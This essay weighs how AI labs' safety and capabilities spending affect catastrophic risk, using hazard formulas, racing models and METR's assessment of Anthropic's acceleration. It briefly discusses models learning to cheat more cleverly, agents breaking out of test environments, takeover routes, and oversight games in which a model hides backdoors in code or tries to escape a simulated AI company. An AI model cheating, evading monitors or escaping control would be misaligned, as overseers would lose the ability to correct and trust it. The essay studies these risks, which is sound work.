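Gan's simulations of hypothetical scenarios show the same thing. In one, a plan that moves compute from customers into safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%. In another, a plan with the same limit on what customers give up lowers it from 25% to 14%. The sacrifice is about the same in both, but the first lab remains more than three times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Timing also matters, because knowledge gained early protects everything that comes later. Two labs with the same average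 share could therefore end up with different risks if one did its safety research earlier.

This argument assumes that the research works. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that no available fix is reliable yet. Paul Christiano is an insider who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If he is right, a lab could spend half its budget on safety and still lack a method it could trust with a dangerous model.

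Bengio and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether technical work could solve the problems in time, and they didn't claim that a third would be enough. They wanted developers to have to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* likewise asks frontier developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. A lab could fail that test while spending a third of its budget on safety, or pass it with a weak model while spending very little.

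## The case that capabilities spending raises risk whatever the share

People who hold the capabilities view object that neither the amount nor the share of safety spending accounts for time. The more a lab spends on capabilities, the sooner one of its models will be able to do serious harm, and the less time safety researchers will have to prepare. A larger safety budget can make up for some of the lost time, but only where more money speeds up the work.

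### How a lab can improve on both measures and fall behind

Suppose the large lab from the opening section expects to build a model that could escape its control in 36 months. Its safety researchers expect to finish a method for containing such a model in 24 months, a year early. More people and compute would speed up eight months of that work but not the other 16, because outsiders need time to try to break the method and some faults show up only after a model has been in use for a while.

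The lab now quadruples its capabilities spending, from $19 billion a year to $76 billion. If the pace of research rises with the square root of spending, much as it does with compute in Gan's model, the dangerous model arrives in 18 months. To compensate, the lab raises its safety spending fivefold, to $5 billion, which raises safety's share from 5% to 6.2%. The eight months of work shrink to 1.6, and the method is ready after 17.6 months. The lab's safety spending is higher than before in both amount and share, but its margin has fallen from a year to about 12 days.

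Had the lab raised safety spending to $5 billion and left capabilities spending alone, it would have had more than 18 months to spare.

The example depends on the 16 months that money can't shorten. If the lab could speed up all its safety work fivefold, the method would be ready in under five months and the margin would be slightly bigger than at the start. Chen and colleagues' automated research suggests that some safety work can go very fast, at least where a benchmark can measure the result. Nobody has a good estimate of how much safety work this applies to.

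### Carlsmith's safety range

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same contest in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). His "capability frontier" is the most capable AI anyone has built, and his "safety range" covers the levels of capability people know how to develop and use safely. Things go well only while the top of the safety range stays above the frontier. Safety research extends the range, and "capability restraint" holds back the frontier. People also need to evaluate risk well, or they won't know which is ahead.

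In this model, risk depends on whether safety work has extended the range far enough, not on the amount or share a lab spends on safety. Capabilities spending matters most at the lab with the most capable model, because that lab moves the frontier. If the small lab spends $0.6 billion on catching up with what others can already do, the frontier stays where it was, although one more company then has a powerful model to manage.

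The picture simplifies by treating capability as a single scale. A model can be beyond the safety range in hacking and well inside it in biology. The limit of the safety range is also often unknown. When OpenAI released Astra after testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, nobody knew whether it was within that range.

Carlsmith takes the promise of automated safety research seriously. His companion essay, *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help a great deal with safety but not yet capable enough to overpower people. If such a stage exists, it is a reason to keep developing AI until we reach it and then to stay there for as long as the help is needed, but a lab that is quadrupling its capabilities budget will pass through it quickly.

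### Hurry and the care taken at each level

In the argument so far, safety researchers have less time but work as carefully as before. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that haste also makes developers less careful. The paper opposes the view that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of thinking, before its rivals do. It defines racing as letting the goal of getting there first drive most decisions about AI development. It argues that anyone who races will give up some safety for an advantage, so each new level of capability gets less testing, a less cautious release and less time for society to adjust.

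They take the trade between speed and safety mostly from earlier work, and a lab can spend heavily without racing in their sense. OpenAI's August pause came in the middle of a year of very heavy spending. But their list of what could go wrong adds something to the capabilities view. They count as catastrophic anything that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they name five routes to it:

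- A misaligned AGI takes power from people.
- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.
- Rapid advances cause one disruption after another until society can't recover.
- People hand over more and more decisions to well-behaved AI systems until they no longer control the outcome.

Labs aim their safety budgets mainly at the first of these dangers. The budgets may also reduce the second by funding controls on who can use a model. They do almost nothing about a preventive war or a society that can't keep up, and success on the first danger could even make it harder for society to keep up, because people hand more over to systems they trust. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about these dangers, capabilities spending brings them all forward, and no safety share of a lab's budget would be high enough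 to offset that.

They also fairly describe the argument from access, which counts against their view. How much that argument weakens their view depends on how much researchers can still learn from the models they already have.

### METR's evidence on how fast Anthropic is moving

All of this assumes that more spending speeds up progress. The best outside assessment of a lab's rate of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on it between August and October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute records, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

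METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

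The estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. It also relies on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz concedes that with released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise no change in pace. Much of the work in a real job also lacks the clear right answer that a well-specified task has.

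METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative. METR was still free to give its main conclusions and to disclose that cuts had been made. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. He may well be right, but outsiders have to take METR's word for the more persuasive part of the case.

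METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with a weaker model, they had estimated about half that.

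*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a twelvefold gain for researchers can be consistent with a doubling of progress. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.) Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside bigger training runs, so doubling overall progress through algorithms alone requires finding improvements two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as researchers' labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold.

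### Tadepalli's reply about research compute

The case that spending raises risk seems weaker if AI rather than money explains the acceleration. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR's figure attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but not the compute that researchers use to test ideas. A lab whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has good reason to buy more of that compute.

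Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, in which

software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is research compute. Suppose AI doubles *L*. If the lab leaves *C* alone, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If it doubles *C* as well, progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI, which leaves 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, with 20% unexplained. These last figures come from Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of the post written by an AI model.

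The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is that he has no data on Anthropic's research compute. He infers its growth from what a sensible lab would do, assuming that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last. The cost probably rises, since the lab must either find more chips or take them from training and customers. According to Barlark's account of the calculation, AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. A lab might also be slow to reallocate its chips, but METR's figure would hold only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year.

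METR's figure would also hold if labour counted for 90% of progress and compute for 10%, but that split seems unlikely. In a formula of this type, a company that spends its money well will spend on each input in proportion to its exponent, and MiniMax spent three times as much on research compute as on staff. The comparison is somewhat imprecise, because AI agents do the work of labour but add to the compute bill. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August.

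A harder problem for Tadepalli is that Anthropic's compute spending was already growing about fourfold a year before the acceleration began. Steady growth in research compute would help explain steady progress, but research compute can explain the acceleration only if its growth sped up, and the company's published totals don't show whether it did.

Part of the disagreement is about what "explains" means. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made it worth buying, then AI caused both gains, and crediting it with 80% is reasonable. But someone deciding whether to limit a lab's spending needs to know what would happen if compute stayed fixed. By Tadepalli's formula, doubling the productivity of a lab's research labour would then speed the lab up by 46% instead of 100%. Limiting compute would therefore remove a good part of the acceleration but not all of it, and Tadepalli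 thinks the result favours rules on research compute.

The split also matters for Anthropic's policy. The company promises to treat progress as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI helped much, if the plausible cause is AI's contribution rather than extra compute. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. If Tadepalli is right, there is more doubt than she allows about whether AI's contribution is the plausible cause.

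AI progress can also speed up while the present danger is low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On the capabilities view, both can be true because faster progress shortens the time before the risk stops being low.

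### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Amodei made the best-known version of this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which asked for capabilities to grow more slowly so that prevention could catch up. He called for government regulation and for the industry to support a broader slowdown. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax", Ghaffary reports, while Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace themselves safely.

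Amodei published the essay while METR's team was working inside his company and finding that the company had roughly doubled its pace. That is consistent with his argument, because he was asking for the whole industry to slow down. But it means a lab's leaders can sincerely want to go slower and still keep spending money to go faster. In the worked example, Amodei wants the version where capabilities spending stays at $19 billion and the safety researchers get their 18 months.

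### When waiting is dangerous too

The main objection to the capabilities view is that more time doesn't always reduce risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep large arsenals. Step risk comes with a particular change, such as switching on a more capable model. Moving faster reduces state risk, but it doesn't reduce step risk and may increase it.

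Suppose the world has to pass through one dangerous level of AI to reach a safe one. Each month at the dangerous level carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and the steps into and out of that level are each risky too.

| | Slow | Fast, equally careful | Fast, less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months at the dangerous level | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| State risk over that time | 21% | 11% | 11% |
| Risk of each step | 5% | 5% | 15% |
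| Total chance of catastrophe | 29% | 20% | 36% |

Going twice as fast is safer here unless it raises the risk of each step from 5% to more than about 10.6%. So someone who wants to slow down has to show either that speed makes each step much riskier or that the extra time is useful.

Economist Philip Trammell and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner develop the case for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). They study how the pace of technology as a whole affects the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. Acceleration may raise the hazard in the short run, but it reduces the time spent at each level of technology. It also makes people richer sooner, and richer people will give up more for safety because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose is worth more. With good policy, the hazard rises and then falls as technology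 advances, so acceleration brings the safer period closer.

This result rules out the simple claim that faster progress must mean more risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say it fails when policy is bad or when acceleration itself adds to the total risk. People who worry about AI labs believe both are happening. Competing companies don't choose the level of caution that would be best for everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to look like the less careful column of the table. A lab's capabilities budget also speeds up AI in particular, without necessarily speeding up the laws, defences and safety research that would make it less dangerous.

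The result also depends on a safer period following. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the catastrophes they describe could happen at several stages, some long after the first AGI. If the next level carries a 2% monthly risk of catastrophe instead of being safe, arriving a year early means an extra year at that level, which adds a risk of about 21% for that year.

The risk of waiting depends heavily on the capability level at which it happens. In the example, waiting at the dangerous level carries a 1% risk each month, and safety researchers would have to learn a lot to justify it. Waiting just below that level carries much less risk, and researchers can use the time to make the next step safer. If METR is right that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, that favours slowing down early rather than late, at least as far as the danger comes from AI. A delay still prolongs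 other dangers that better AI would have helped reduce, such as pandemics.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works to speed up science and technology, also doubts that slowing down is the right response. *The Launch Sequence* (2025), its collection of project proposals, focuses on building defences faster. One proposal would use AI to rewrite widely used open-source software in a programming language that rules out many common security holes. Projects like this lower state risk, and better coding models make them cheaper, so a slowdown could delay the defence along with the threat. But existing models could do much of the rewriting while labs hold back the next ones. Secure software would also do little about a model that misleads its own developers, the kind of failure the 16 months in the worked example were meant to address.

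## How fast safety work must grow as capabilities spending grows

Capabilities spending increases the danger from a lab's models, and safety spending reduces it. Much of the disagreement between the amount, share and capabilities views is about how strong these effects are. A formula with two elasticities can give the conditions under which each view is right.

### The hazard formula

Let *C* be a lab's capabilities spending and *S* its safety spending, both in billions of dollars a year, and suppose that

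hazard = *A* × *C*^*a* / *S*^*b*

A 1% increase in capabilities spending raises the hazard by about *a* percent, and a 1% increase in safety spending lowers it by about *b* percent. The constant *A* covers everything else, such as how careful the staff are.

To bring in safety's share, write *T* for the lab's total spending and *s* for the share. The lab then spends *sT* on safety and (1 − *s*)*T* on capabilities, which gives

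hazard = *A* × (1 − *s*)^*a* × *s*^(−*b*) × *T*^(*a* − *b*)

If the lab grows and keeps its share fixed, only the last factor changes. Growth then raises the hazard if *a* is greater than *b*, lowers it if *a* is less than *b*, and leaves it unchanged if they are equal.

The amount view is right about the hazard if *a* is close to zero, because then only safety spending matters. The share view is right if *a* equals *b*, because then the hazard depends only on the share. If *a* is greater than *b*, the capabilities view is right, and even a rising share may not be enough. The ratio *a*/*b* is the elasticity of the need for safety work from the opening section.

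The table shows the formula's results for three pairs of elasticities when the large lab doubles its budget from $20 billion to $40 billion.

| | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1 | *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard if the share stays at 5% | Down 29% | Unchanged | Up 41% |
| Hazard if the share rises to 6% | Down 41% | Down 18% | Up 28% |
| Share that keeps the hazard unchanged | 3.6% | 5% | 9.1% |

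The middle row is the growth case from the opening section. In that case, the lab becomes safer as long as *a* is less than about 1.28 times *b*.

If *a* is twice *b*, as in the last column, no fixed share is enough for long. If the large lab's budget grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, the lab has to raise safety's share from 5% to about 16% after one year and 36% after two to keep its hazard level constant. The one-third share that Bengio and colleagues asked for would be more than enough in the first year but too little by the end of the second.

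Keeping the hazard constant is also a low standard, because the risk still adds up over the years. Suppose the large lab wants to cut its hazard to a tenth. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, it could raise safety spending from $1 billion to $100 billion or cut capabilities spending from $19 billion to $1.9 billion. If *b* were 2, it would only need to raise safety spending to about $3.2 billion. Whether a lab can reduce its hazard enough by spending more on safety, or has to spend less on capabilities, therefore depends heavily on *b*.

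### The two labs compared

The large lab spends about 32 times as much as the small lab on capabilities and 2.5 times as much on safety. By the formula, its hazard is lower only if 2.5^*b* is greater than 32^*a*, so *b* must be more than about 3.8 times *a*. If both elasticities are 1, the large lab is nearly 13 times as hazardous as the small one.

This condition is much stricter than the one for growth. If *b* is twice *a*, the large lab gets safer as it grows at a constant share, but it is still more dangerous than the small lab. A truthful claim that last year's expansion lowered its risk would therefore not show that it is the safer of the two.

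So far each lab has used only its own safety research. If both labs instead publish all their safety research, each can use the results of the full $1.4 billion of safety spending, and the labs differ only in capabilities spending. The large lab is then the more hazardous one for any value of *b*, provided that *a* is above zero, even though it paid for 71% of the shared research.

The sum of the two hazards is a reasonable approximation of the total hazard while both are small. With *A* set to 1, the resulting numbers are meaningful only relative to one another.

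| Summed hazard | *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | *a* = 0.25, *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs, sharing all safety research | 14 | 1.5 |
| Small lab alone, with only its own research | 1.5 | 5.5 |

In the first case, closing the large lab removes nearly all the danger, even though the small lab becomes 3.5 times as hazardous without the large lab's research. In the second, capabilities spending adds little danger and safety research is very effective, so closing the large lab raises the small lab's hazard more than twelvefold and leaves the world worse off.

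The second case requires a high *b*. If *a* is 1, closing the large lab makes the world more dangerous only if *b* is above about 2.8. Assuming full sharing also overstates the large lab's contribution to safety, because the money it spends on protecting its own products doesn't help the small lab. If the large lab closed, the research it had already published would still be available, so only its future research would be lost.

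### Where the formula comes from

The formula comes from economic models of whole societies. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, built the first of these in *Life and Growth* (2013). He asked how a society should divide its workers and scientists between ordinary consumption and goods that save lives, such as drugs, seatbelts and pollution scrubbers. In his model, a person's mortality rate is *h*^(−*β*), where *h* is the amount of life-saving goods per person. Consumption does not raise mortality, so this is the lab formula with *a* set to zero. If society keeps this division fixed, both sectors grow and mortality falls towards zero.

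Jones considered dangerous progress in a separate model, which he compared to Russian roulette. Each generation chooses whether to do research, which will probably make it richer but has a small chance of killing it. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, poor generations do the research and a sufficiently rich one stops, because it has more to lose and less to gain. The version that Jones (2016) published under the same title in the *Journal of Political Economy* likewise concludes that the best rate of consumption growth may be well below the feasible rate.

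Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, adapted Jones's main model to catastrophes that threaten everyone. His hazard rate is

*δ* × *C*^*ε* × *H*^(−*β*)

where *C* is total consumption, *H* is total safety goods and *δ* is a constant. This has exactly the form of the lab formula, with *ε* in place of *a* and *β* in place of *b*. He added consumption because people create these risks through the same technologies that make them rich. He also replaced amounts per person with totals, since the danger from climate change, for example, depends on all the world's emissions.

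With a fixed split between consumption and safety, the hazard in this model grows at (*ε* − *β*) times the growth rate of total consumption. The same condition applies to the labs, and it also appears in a model of competing developers by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager. Aschenbrenner describes *ε* − *β* as, in a sense, "the fragility of the world". He notes that earlier economists implicitly set it to zero by assuming that a constant fraction of output would be enough to prevent catastrophes. The share view makes the same assumption about labs. Even if that assumption is exactly right, the hazard stays at a constant level above zero, so a catastrophe is certain eventually.

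However, a society can change its split. Aschenbrenner finds that if *ε* is only moderately greater than *β*, growing wealth can move workers and scientists into safety fast enough to make the hazard rise and then fall, as described in the last section. The working paper that followed, *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020), has the same central result.

In the 2019 draft's model, if *ε* is too far above *β*, even moving nearly everyone into safety work can't save the world. This happens when (*ε* − *β*)/*β* is greater than a number that measures how well growth in the population of researchers turns into growth in output. Aschenbrenner cites estimates of that number for the whole economy between 0.5 and 2. The elasticities in the last column of the first table, 1 and 0.5, make (*ε* − *β*)/*β* equal to 1, which is within that range, so a world with those elasticities might or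 might not be able to save itself in his model. A lab can shift toward safety more easily than a society can, because it can stop increasing its capabilities budget without making anyone go hungry.

Aschenbrenner admits that his evidence on the elasticities is thin. World output has grown enormously over the past century and so, arguably, has the danger of a man-made catastrophe. The share of output that people spend on preventing one seems to have risen from roughly nothing. If the danger grew despite a rising share, *ε* must be greater than *β*. But he could not find good data on safety spending, and much of the rise in danger came from particular inventions, above all nuclear weapons, which a smooth formula describes badly. His numerical illustration uses *ε* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.3. With those values, the large lab would need to raise its share only from 5% to 6.2% when it doubled its budget.

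According to a comment in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the safety researcher Carl Shulman's main objection to the 2020 paper was that it treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world. This objection concerns whether anyone will move resources into safety in time, and doesn't affect the condition for a fixed split.

### A different formula, a different answer

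In the later version of the model, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the hazard depends on the level of technology and on the fraction of possible consumption that society does not give up for safety. Applied to a lab, with total spending standing in for technology, that becomes

hazard = *A* × *T*^*p* × (1 − *s*)^*q*

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that *q* is greater than *p*. A society can then lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety. For the large lab, this would mean keeping capabilities spending at $19 billion and giving every new dollar to safety researchers.

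In this version, growth at a fixed share always raises the hazard, and the large lab is always more hazardous than the small one. The share needed to offset growth is also much higher. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses *p* = 1 and *q* = 2, partly to make the illustration clear. With those values, a lab at 5% that doubles its budget has to raise its share to about 33% to keep its hazard level, compared with 9% under the first formula with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. (That this is close to the famous one third is a coincidence.)

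The two formulas differ most for labs that spend very little on safety. If a lab with a fixed budget raises safety's share from 1% to 2%, its hazard falls by 30% under the first formula, again with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, because its safety spending has doubled. The hazard falls by only 2% under the second formula, because the lab has moved just one more percent of its budget to safety.

The first formula seems better for research and testing, where a team with almost no money will presumably look for the most obvious faults first. The second suits restraint, which can be a sacrifice for safety even when it involves no safety spending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count a ban on a risky technology as such a sacrifice, alongside money for protective services, and a lab that shelves a finished model makes the same kind of sacrifice without adding to its safety budget. Real labs do both, so anyone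 who quotes a required share should say which kind of safety effort it covers.

### Why the elasticities won't stay fixed

Taken literally, the share view gives an absurd result for tiny companies. If both elasticities are 1, then by the first formula a start-up that spends $1 million on capabilities and $10,000 on safety is about five times as hazardous as the large lab. But the start-up's model can't do much harm, whatever the company spends on safety. So *a* must be close to zero while models are weak and become large as they approach a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A lab's next doubling could therefore be dangerous even after years of evidence that growth was harmless.

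The hazard also depends on what the capabilities money buys. A billion dollars spent making a chatbot faster and cheaper probably adds less danger than a billion spent training agents to break into computer systems, though both count as capabilities spending. A lab can therefore lower its hazard without changing *C* or *S* by moving money from the second kind of work to the first.

The first formula also uses only a single year's spending. It therefore assigns no hazard to a lab that cuts its capabilities budget to zero, even if the lab is still running a dangerous model. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) stresses that, for society as a whole, standing still isn't perfectly safe if a risky technology already exists. The formula also has no term for step risk.

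Safety knowledge also accumulates, as it does in Gan's simulations, but this makes little difference for a lab that is growing very fast. If safety spending has quadrupled every year and came to $1 billion last year, the total for all years is only about $1.33 billion, so three quarters of it was spent last year. The total also quadruples each year, so the condition on *a* and *b* stays the same.

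Safety spending makes more difference when a lab slows down. Suppose this lab stops building more capable models for a year but keeps spending $1 billion on safety. Its accumulated safety research grows by 75%, and with *b* = 0.5 its hazard falls by about a quarter. If the lab had kept growing, much of that research would have gone into catching up with new models. The gain is smaller if old safety methods stop working, but that happens mainly when the models change.

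On any single problem, *b* probably falls as spending rises. The scores of Chen and colleagues' agents levelled off, which suggests such a fall. But money can also let researchers work on new problems, and a method that works could raise *b* sharply.

Nobody can estimate either elasticity from catastrophes, because there haven't been any. Smaller incidents, such as agents breaking out of test environments, are more common, but labs that monitor more find more of them, so a rising count can be a sign of better safety work. The remaining source of evidence is experiments in which researchers vary the models' abilities.

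### Evidence from oversight games

One such experiment tested oversight, in which one AI model checks the work of another that may be trying to get around it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games between an overseer (the Guard) and a model that tries to thwart it (the Houdini). They measured how each side's results changed with its general ability.

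Engels and colleagues scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In each game, every model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They then plotted these against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The slope of the resulting line is how many points a model gains at the game for each extra point of general ability.

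These slopes fit into the hazard formula if a model's general rating rises by the same number of points each time spending on it doubles. The odds that the Houdini wins then have the form *C*^*a*/*S*^*b*, where *C* is spending on the Houdini, *S* is spending on the Guard, and *a*/*b* is the Houdini's slope divided by the Guard's. This inference goes beyond what Engels and colleagues claim, but it makes their results relevant to budgets.

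| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Slopes | Success of repeated oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid discovery by five villagers while eliminating them | Both rise, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge, against an opponent who argues the other side | Guard's rises, Houdini's is flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful behaviour in a working program | Houdini's rises steeply, Guard's is nearly flat | 10.0% |
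| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a simulated crisis | Guard's rises, Houdini's is mostly flat | 9.4% |

In three of the four games, the overseer gains more from general ability than its opponent, the Houdini, which corresponds to *b* > *a*. The Houdini gains almost nothing in Debate and Wargames, so those games come close to meeting the conditions for the amount view. Backdoor Code favours the capabilities view, and it is also the game most like the work of agents at AI labs, who write a great deal of code.

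The Backdoor Code result may overstate the danger, though. To win, the Houdini has to write a program that passes its normal tests, misbehaves on one chosen input and doesn't make the Guard suspicious. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no better at fooling the Guard than those of weaker models. Once nearly every backdoor works, this advantage should disappear.

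Engels and colleagues expect slopes to change in this way. In their general model, a player's skill stays flat until the player is capable enough to play at all, then rises, and levels off when the player has nothing left to learn. They saw all three phases in a simple counting game with a perfect strategy. So an elasticity measured on this year's models may be badly wrong for next year's.

The last column of the table shows that safety work can be gaining on capabilities while the risk is still far too high. It gives the success rate of a scheme in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. The figures are for a final model 400 points above the first overseer, with the number of steps chosen to give the best result. Wargames has favourable slopes, but oversight succeeds less than one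 time in ten because the Guard starts from such a weak position. In the hazard formula, that weak starting position corresponds to a large *A*.

Even Debate, the best of the four, fails nearly half the time, and the success rates fall further when the gap between the models is wider. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite American safety standards that require a nuclear reactor to have less than one chance in 10,000 a year of core damage.

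These results don't directly measure the hazard at a lab. The experiment used models such as GPT-4o, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. In Wargames, another model narrated and decided whether the escape had succeeded. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated escape is very different from a real one, and that advanced debaters might collude to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's mistakes.

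The slopes measure the value of a cleverer Guard, but a lab gets one largely by spending money on capabilities. In the games, the Guard is trustworthy by assumption, whereas a lab's safety budget pays for making the model trustworthy enough to use as an overseer. If that work fails, the lab has paid for a second powerful model that it can't trust. If it succeeds, some of the capabilities spending also lowers the hazard, and the true value of *a* is smaller than the Houdini's slope suggests.

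## How one lab's total spending changes what its rivals do

In the hazard formula, the danger from a lab depends on that lab's spending, which depends partly on its rivals. A lab that fears falling behind may speed up or take less care, so one lab's progress can make another lab more dangerous. This change in rivals' speed or caution is the race effect.

Rivals respond mainly to what a lab's models can do. If the small lab from the opening section adds $0.2 billion to its safety budget, safety's share of its spending rises from 40% to 50%, but the large lab has little reason to react because the small lab's models are about as capable as before. If the small lab instead grows to $20 billion a year and keeps safety's share at 40%, it spends $12 billion on capabilities and becomes a serious competitor to the large lab. As Rodriguez points out, every week a company holds back gives its rivals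 a chance to release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) set a lab's chance of winning the race equal to its models' performance divided by the total for all labs. If performance rises with the square root of capabilities spending, the small lab's growth cuts the large lab's chance of winning from 85% to 56%. The growth also increases what the large lab gains from racing. Spending 10% more on capabilities now adds 1.2 percentage points to its chance of winning, up from 0.6 before. The small lab's safety share doesn't enter the calculation.

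### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

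Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is the teams' "enmity". A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing is therefore as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1, and the teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

1. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
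2. If it does, it wins, and its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
4. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is lower, because any more caution would tempt the second team to overtake. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. If the second team closes half the gap, the chance rises to 85%. The second team still loses, and only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so all of the added danger comes from the leader lowering its safety level in response.

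The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, which means capability can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. The figures follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Whose capability the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
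| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. In the top row, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero where that would be negative. A team that lowers its safety runs the extra risk only if it wins. With more competitors it is less likely to win, but it gains the same advantage over them, so it has more reason to lower its safety. More teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then lower their safety, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

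Lower enmity always helps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the model to a pledge by every firm to give away part of its winnings. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the firms think that money going to good causes is 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.625, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead raises its safety level from 0.3 to 0.48.

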